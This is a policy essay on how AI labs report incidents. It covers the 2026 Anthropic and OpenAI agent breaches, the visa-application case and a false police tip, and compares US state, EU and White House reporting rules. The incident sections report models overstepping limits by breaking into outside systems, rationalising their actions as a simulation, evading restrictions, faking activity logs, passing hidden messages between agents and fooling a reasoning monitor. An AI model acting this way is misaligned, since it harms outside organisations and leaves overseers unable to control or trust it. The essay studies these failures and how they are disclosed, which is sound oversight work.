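In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. On September 9, after further experiments, the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims." It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

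Several other details also became less reassuring:

| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four, the earliest in January |
| The company with the database | A model extracted credentials and reached the data | It also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| The newest model | Stopped once it realized that its target was real | In most reruns from the same point, it continued the attack |

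Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet begun its investigation. Preparing for this outside review led the company to discover that its first search had missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A lab that publishes within a week will get some things wrong, and Anthropic corrected itself publicly without any known demand from a regulator. But every correction made the company look worse than its first account had. Readers should treat a lab's first explanation of a failure as provisional, especially when the lab blames the test setup.

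In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its recent security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. It now requires partners to isolate their tests, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor each run live. A new program blocks any attempt to leave the test environment and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, this kind of live blocking reliably caught such attempts. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the malicious package, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

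In another case, an outside tester had the evidence. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, on October 23. Anthropic could take its time over the analysis but did not control when the public first heard of the incident.

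### The visa applications

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed another group of failures. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around data restrictions, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. The company wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It said some involved government websites but did not name the agencies.

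A State Department official gave details that Anthropic had left out, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The official said that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

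Anthropic withheld the organizations' names because they had asked it to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The second reason makes sense for the server flaw but is weaker for a form that anyone can fill in. The phrase "a sensitive form" also gives readers little idea that 20 visa applications were involved. "Minimal impact" describes the outcome, which depended partly on luck. A false homicide tip could send detectives after an innocent person, so it was a near miss even if it did no harm.

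A White House task force on AI responded by telling all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional." According to Curi and colleagues, the task force did not say how it would penalize companies that did not report them. Anthropic had revised its evaluation process by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

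Nineteen of the 20 applications came after Anthropic had disclosed its first break-ins and started tightening its security tests. Those changes may not have covered the kind of test that produced the applications. In September the company had reported that its search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. That could still be true, since filing a false form is less serious than breaking into a company. Either the search did not cover these transcripts or Anthropic was looking for something worse.

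### How long discovery took

| Failure | Event | Discovery | Public | Event to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service | June 26 | July 5 | Early August | 9 days | About a month |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 30 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
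| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | 6 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| First visa application | May | Late September | October 9 | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Other 19 applications | August | Late September | October 9 | 3 to 9 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |

The labs usually published within weeks of understanding a breach of someone else's systems. Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone knew there was anything to report, whereas Cruise delayed telling others what it already knew.

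A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would therefore not have revealed Anthropic's cases much sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* made a similar point about existing reporting duties, and described Anthropic's account as a record of how expensive it is to find out about such incidents. A lab that never runs such a search has nothing to disclose, and may look safer than one that does.

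Another firm's incident clearly prompted Anthropic's July search. It also led indirectly to the discovery of the fourth case, through the preparations for METR. Anthropic has not explained what led it to the visa applications in September, although its wider monitoring and new policy of regular reports probably helped. The timing of Anthropic's disclosures resembles the clusters of car recalls, except that Anthropic seems to have had nothing to hold back until it searched.

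### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators depend on a lab's staff to tell them what to examine. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later.

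OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI did not publish the details.

Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident at the company's invitation. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

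Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may be allowed to talk to an evaluator and still send something the agreement does not cover, such as another customer's data or an unrepaired security flaw. A company could also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To tell which happened, outsiders would need the policy, the messages, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. A court may eventually see such documents in the Figure lawsuit, but the OpenAI dispute has so far produced only public statements.

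The effect on other employees is the same whichever side is right. The three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable. If researchers can lose their jobs over how they talk to METR, and nobody explains what is acceptable, the safest course is to answer only the questions METR asks, much as Cruise's staff did when briefing regulators.

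Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this problem more directly because it allows employees to share confidential information. Written permission like this protects a candid employee better than a general promise of openness, if the company honors it. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its first term is only eight weeks, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

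### Why labs may behave differently from robotics firms

AI labs have more opportunity to stay silent about a failure than Cruise had in San Francisco. A robotaxi crash leaves a damaged car, witnesses and often a video, while an agent that breaks into a computer leaves traces only in records. Two of the organizations that Anthropic contacted had not found these traces. Hugging Face did find traces of a break-in, but could not tell whose model had left them.

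The labs also have much richer records than a carmaker. They can search millions of old transcripts for a failure nobody noticed, and they can restart a model at a chosen moment to see what it does if the evidence changes. Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe could not do that with the car's operator. In the malicious package case, Anthropic altered the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Without these experiments, Anthropic might still blame the test setup for the incident.

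These records can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. In July, Anthropic accepted such reasoning as an explanation. Outsiders can check only the transcripts that a lab releases. Anthropic has published the transcript in which its model uploaded the package, but has withheld others to protect the affected companies.

Research culture probably explains some of the labs' openness. Their staff write papers as part of their work, want other researchers' respect, and can find jobs elsewhere. Between July 30 and October 23, Anthropic published five long posts about its models' misconduct, while Tesla was still redacting its driver-assistance crash descriptions. The OpenAI dismissals suggest this openness has limits when staff, rather than executives, decide what to share.

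Financial incentives may encourage or discourage disclosure. WDBO reported in September that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the fall. A firm in that position has a reason to avoid bad news, but also a reason to disclose it before investors can complain that the firm hid it. Anthropic published in October, but it also had to deal with the agencies whose websites its models had used, so its openness is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody else were involved.

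### The predictions and hidden failures

OpenAI and Anthropic announced these fixes more slowly, which fits the prediction that labs move faster on faults users can reproduce. OpenAI published its full plan 52 days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service, and Anthropic described its main repairs 39 days after it found the first suspicious transcripts. The comparable delays were three days for ChatGPT's flattery and 16 days for Grok's images. The comparison is rough, because rebuilding a test environment takes longer than changing a prompt, and Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the first day.

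As predicted, both labs restarted work before outsiders had tested their fixes. OpenAI resumed evaluations on July 7 and lost control of its agents the next day. Anthropic had resumed its internal and external security tests by August 31, before it announced its agreement with METR. OpenAI was more cautious after the Hugging Face breach and kept ExploitGym switched off while it rebuilt the environment.

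OpenAI's early July fix clearly did not hold, since agents escaped again through a different flaw. The August visa applications are a doubtful example of a failed fix, because Anthropic's July measures were aimed at break-ins. It is too early to judge the later fixes, which are only months old, because the prediction allows a year. In Anthropic's simulations, its newer models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, down from about 80 percent for Mythos 5, so the company can't rely on the models alone to prevent a recurrence.

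No first written report to a regulator is public in these cases, so the prediction about what labs leave out of such reports remains untested. The labs' public posts are a partial substitute. Both labs omitted important facts at first, but later volunteered earlier warnings or incidents that they had not been asked about on any form. Cruise volunteered less before it lost its permit.

The prediction about costly changes fits these cases least well. OpenAI shut down a research model and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, although no authority is known to have threatened either company with a fine or the loss of a permit at the time. They may have feared losing customers or facing stricter laws. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, because no customer was using the research model. It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the same breach in a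 version without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

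## Rules for reporting AI incidents

No US federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some general duties can apply, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. But a lab that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed.

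Three states and the European Union have written reporting rules specifically for AI. A White House task force has demanded reports but has not issued a rule.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act and code of practice | White House task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Yes; the code is voluntary | Demand made in October 2026 |
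| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Incidents involving AI models, with no precise definition |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Immediately |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office | Federal government; reporting system still in development |
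| Public access | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymized summary from 2028 | Audit summaries from 2028 | No general right to read reports | None announced |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None stated |
| Power to investigate or check a remedy | Attorney general can investigate; no routine check of remedies | Attorney general can sue; no routine check of remedies | Attorney general can sue; yearly outside audit of safety practices | Can demand documents, test models and require corrective measures | None stated |

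### The state laws

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The term covers four events:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
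- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without injuries or enormous damage. By comparison, NHTSA generally requires a report when a driverless car crash causes at least $1,000 of damage, a millionth of the $1 billion figure.

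The laws also leave out many models. California and New York cover only those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below this line, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that an agent's danger depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it than on training compute.

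A covered lab doesn't have to write much. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has the same list. Neither state asks about earlier warnings or the remedy. A lab that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Anthropic's account of its break-ins became much worse between July and September 2026, so a state that relied on a first report could be left with the most flattering version. Cruise had less room to give a flattering account because NHTSA asked for post-crash details in its instructions.

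New York's deadline is harder to postpone than California's. The 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not formally decided that one has. A carmaker has five days to report a defect, but those days start only when it decides that the defect exists.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Fines of that size added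 almost nothing to Cruise's incentive to be candid.

California and New York may let labs follow a federal standard instead of the state's own rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict. That standard can be a guidance document. A lab that chooses to follow it and then breaks it violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in either state.

Illinois has the most ambitious law, but lawyers disagree about when parts of it take effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a general start date of January 1, 2027, with certain duties starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for the core duties, including incident reporting.

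From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the results (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Illinois therefore requires more outside checking than California or New York. But unlike the NTSB, the auditor is chosen and paid by the developer. A yearly audit of safety practices also may not test the fix for a particular incident.

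*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bargain in which labs design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. It acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. For incidents, little of that verification exists yet. California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but the law's reporting section gives it no power to demand a lab's logs or test a patch.

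### The EU's reports

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must cover the root cause and corrective action,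 which makes them more like vehicle recall notices than the reports that states require are.

The EU's penalties are also much larger. For a lab with an assumed $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent of that revenue would be $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to the California DMV's power over Cruise's permit than to a fine.

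### The White House's demand

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI labs that they had to disclose and remedy incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Days later, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

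The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is designing a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and other failures. Michael has threatened to use export controls, among other measures, against labs that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Losing foreign customers could cost a lab far more than a state fine. But labs can't tell which omissions would lead to export controls, or whether a candid report would protect them.

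On October 16, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most detailed federal document, a set of voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the lab notices any effect. Near misses have their own definition and reporting channel. The agencies also advise labs to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting.

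According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the task force and AI company leaders set deadlines in December under a separate, nonbinding accord, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could uncover incidents, but because the accord is nonbinding, the government can do little if a company limits what they see.

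### The Hugging Face breach under the rules

At a California legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said the law wasn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The breach caused no known injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage, so only the definition's provision on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that OpenAI's agents had arguably deceived the company. They also thought the test was arguably not designed to provoke such behavior, since it was supposed to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. But they doubted that the breach demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

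The case for a report became stronger after the hearing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The faked logs are good evidence of deception. Their link to a catastrophe that could kill more than 50 people is still debatable, so California's reading remains defensible, but a law that leaves it unclear whether this event must be reported is too narrow.

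Arnold and Llerena also object that a lab may have to finish an investigation before it knows whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous. But officials are supposed to learn from incident reports that there is something to investigate.

A shorter deadline would have helped only with a broader trigger. OpenAI's staff found on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal service, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. They connected the agents to that attack on July 20. If each rule had been in force and had covered both events, the first reports would have been due on these dates:

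| Rule | Internal takeover, found July 5 | Hugging Face breach, found July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 |
| EU code, five days | July 10 | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | July 20 | August 4 |

New York, Illinois and the EU would have had a warning before the Hugging Face attack. But an official could have prevented the attack only by reading the report within days, understanding it and persuading OpenAI to stop the tests.

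OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They note that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The notice was still useful because it gave the AI Office an account it could question.

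Notifying the EU did not trigger an independent investigation or a duty to share the lessons with other developers, because the EU's rules require neither. METR and Redwood investigated only because OpenAI invited them. Mission Local reported that the two groups' inquiry covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the inquiry left out much of what the NTSB examined at Uber.

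In two other cases, labs knew about a failure but delayed reporting it. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A deadline could shorten such delays. But California's and New York's reporting sections would require a lab to tell an organization that its model had hacked it only if the incident put people in imminent danger and that organization was an appropriate authority.

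### GovAI's recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The robot cases support five of them.

| Recommendation | Robot case | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Waymo's cars passed school buses without hitting a child, but the fault justified a recall | Voluntary federal channel |
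| Cover training, testing and internal use | Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in a state that had required no safety filing | State laws cover internal use, but only above their high thresholds |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents | The NTSB found that Uber's staffing and management had contributed to the crash | No general requirement |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent acted | None | No general requirement |
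| Specify which data labs must preserve | Tesla said it could not find a key crash record, which a plaintiffs' expert then traced | Voluntary federal advice on logs |
| Test safe harbors for candid reports | None | Federal advice to limit liability |
| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | Waymo's cars repeated dangerous behavior after patches | Corrective action under the EU code; no routine check in the states |

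Internal testing may matter more for AI than it did for cars. A lab often uses its most capable models internally before it sells them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in this test. Uber's crash in Tempe is a close parallel because an unfinished product harmed someone unconnected to the company. Amazon's delivery drones also crashed at its Oregon test range. Nobody was hurt, but an outside investigation traced one crash to a software update, and Amazon changed the drones before flying them again.

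The argument for independent investigation is that company-led inquiries leave things out or judge them gently. Cruise's law firm, for example, described the company's intent more mildly than Cruise did in its own later admission. An independent body could still miss things and would have to compete with the labs to hire experts, but a lab could not choose which dates the investigation covered.

None of the robot cases depended on identifying the machine's maker. Amazon's drones carry registration numbers, and a crashed robotaxi stays at the scene. Hugging Face, however, knew that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was. That is reason enough to want better attribution, although a rule requiring it would need a technical method that an agent couldn't easily remove or fake.

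Preserved records are more useful if they are also hard to alter, since OpenAI's agents faked some of theirs. New York already requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full text for five years (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026), but this would not necessarily save the logs of a failed test. The SAFE proposal, described in TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, comes closer. It lists nine kinds of evidence to keep, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and the identities of the agents involved.

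The robot cases most clearly support checking fixes. Waymo described its faults in detail and reported that its patches were complete, but its cars then entered closed freeway lanes again. If a lab only has to file a plan, a regulator may not learn that the plan failed until someone else is harmed. Amazon, by contrast, had to satisfy the FAA before its drones could resume deliveries. The equivalent for a serious AI incident would be to keep the affected test or model offline until someone outside the lab had tried to reproduce the failure.

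GovAI also wants labs to share lessons across the industry. Anthropic began first searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement, which is good evidence that one lab's disclosure can expose another's failures. Several labs already have an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found few details about how they use it.

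### Objections to broader reporting

Filling in forms probably costs little. NHTSA's forecast for crash filings works out at about 90 a year per company, and those companies continue to operate. Finding incidents is a greater burden, since Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts. If the law required labs to report only the incidents they happened to find, a lab could save money by searching less. A minimum standard for monitoring would reduce that incentive. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping costs down with periodic reports for less urgent events and, during an emergency, a short notice that the lab can expand later.

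A flood of trivial reports is a more serious risk. NHTSA chose not to require near-miss reports because of the burden on industry. AI labs could produce far more near misses, because they run huge numbers of tests, many of them designed to provoke bad behavior. If a lab had to report every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, officials might overlook the serious ones.

Regulators can manage thousands of reports if someone studies them, as Danish aviation officials did with runway incidents. But a government can also collect reports and do little with them. The FAA, for example, often kept no record of following up on airlines' disclosures. AI regulators could ask for individual reports when an agent gets past a real safeguard or reaches an outside system, and for totals when a test blocks the agent as intended. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as one of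 California's main choices, and the state should decide this before it lowers its reporting threshold.

Some reports could help attackers, because an account of how an agent escaped might describe a flaw that other companies have not repaired. The handling of a security flaw in Unitree's robots is a better guide here than car crash reports, which rarely help anyone cause another crash. The researchers who found the flaw warned Unitree privately before they published. Officials and affected companies could likewise receive the technical details of an AI incident first, and the public could receive them after a repair. The government would also have to protect the reports, because a database of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

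Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold everything than to withhold some details. Several carmakers disclose crash descriptions of the kind Tesla redacts. Labs might have more to lose, because a detailed account could reveal how they train a model. But without publishing the training method, they can still explain that an agent exploited an open internet connection, how long the exploit went unnoticed and what they changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have already done so voluntarily.

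Liability is the hardest objection to answer. Hoefer notes that a report on what failed and what engineers knew would help prevent another incident, but would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Evidence from aviation supports this concern. Reports fell after the Netherlands prosecuted air traffic controllers, and rose after Denmark introduced a duty to report along with immunity and secrecy.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. The White House moved in that direction in mid-November 2026, when it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. This advice would not stop a state attorney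 general or an injured person from suing, so labs may still have their lawyers remove the most useful details from their reports.

A safe harbor can also protect a company that leaves the danger in place, as Southwest did when it kept flying planes with overdue crack checks. A lab should therefore lose the protection if it conceals facts, continues the dangerous test or misses an agreed deadline for the repair. People harmed by the incident should still be able to claim compensation. This would leave labs with some reason to stay silent, but barring those claims would leave victims uncompensated so that the government could get information.

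### Public or confidential reports

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's legislators and governor may receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Everyone else must rely on the yearly anonymized summaries.

The best argument for keeping incident reports confidential comes from Denmark, where the aviation regulator received far fewer reports once the public could read them. Labs can also report sooner when reports are confidential, because they do not have to prepare for press coverage before they know what happened.

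But the Danish reports came mostly from pilots and controllers who feared for their careers, whereas these AI reports come from companies. A company can hire lawyers and has a legal duty to report, so it needs less protection than an employee who admits a mistake. The better lesson from Denmark may be to protect engineers mentioned in a report and staff who speak up.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the law works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the state has received no reports, it could be because no reportable incident happened, because labs failed to notice one, or because they broke the law by not reporting one. Researchers can't check whether labs' first reports leave out earlier warnings, as Cruise's first report left out the dragging.

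The anonymized summaries may not help much. There are only a few large labs, so readers could probably guess which one had an unusual incident, and officials might have to remove almost everything informative to prevent that. Anonymity is easier in aviation. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots' reports go to NASA, which removes identifying details before others see them, and one pilot's mistake can be hard to pick out among thousands of similar ones.

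People already know more about AI incidents because of public scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with asking many of the important questions about Hugging Face. Outsiders could match some of Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes but could not find out why the cars crashed.

A sensible compromise would keep the first report confidential for a fixed period, then require the lab to explain the cause, the harm and the fix publicly. The lab could withhold specific details if it explained why, and officials could extend the delay while a flaw remained unfixed. Labs would probably be somewhat less candid, but they would know from the start what they would eventually have to disclose. The NTSB also publishes its findings after an investigation.

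If the reports stay secret, the public depends on the officials who read them. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the center's independence. The department also includes NIST, one of the agencies that would receive voluntary reports under the October guidance. The White House has built much of its AI policy on an agreement with the labs, so it could find a damaging report politically awkward. It would have more trouble suppressing the report if the lab had to publish the cause and the fix by a fixed date.
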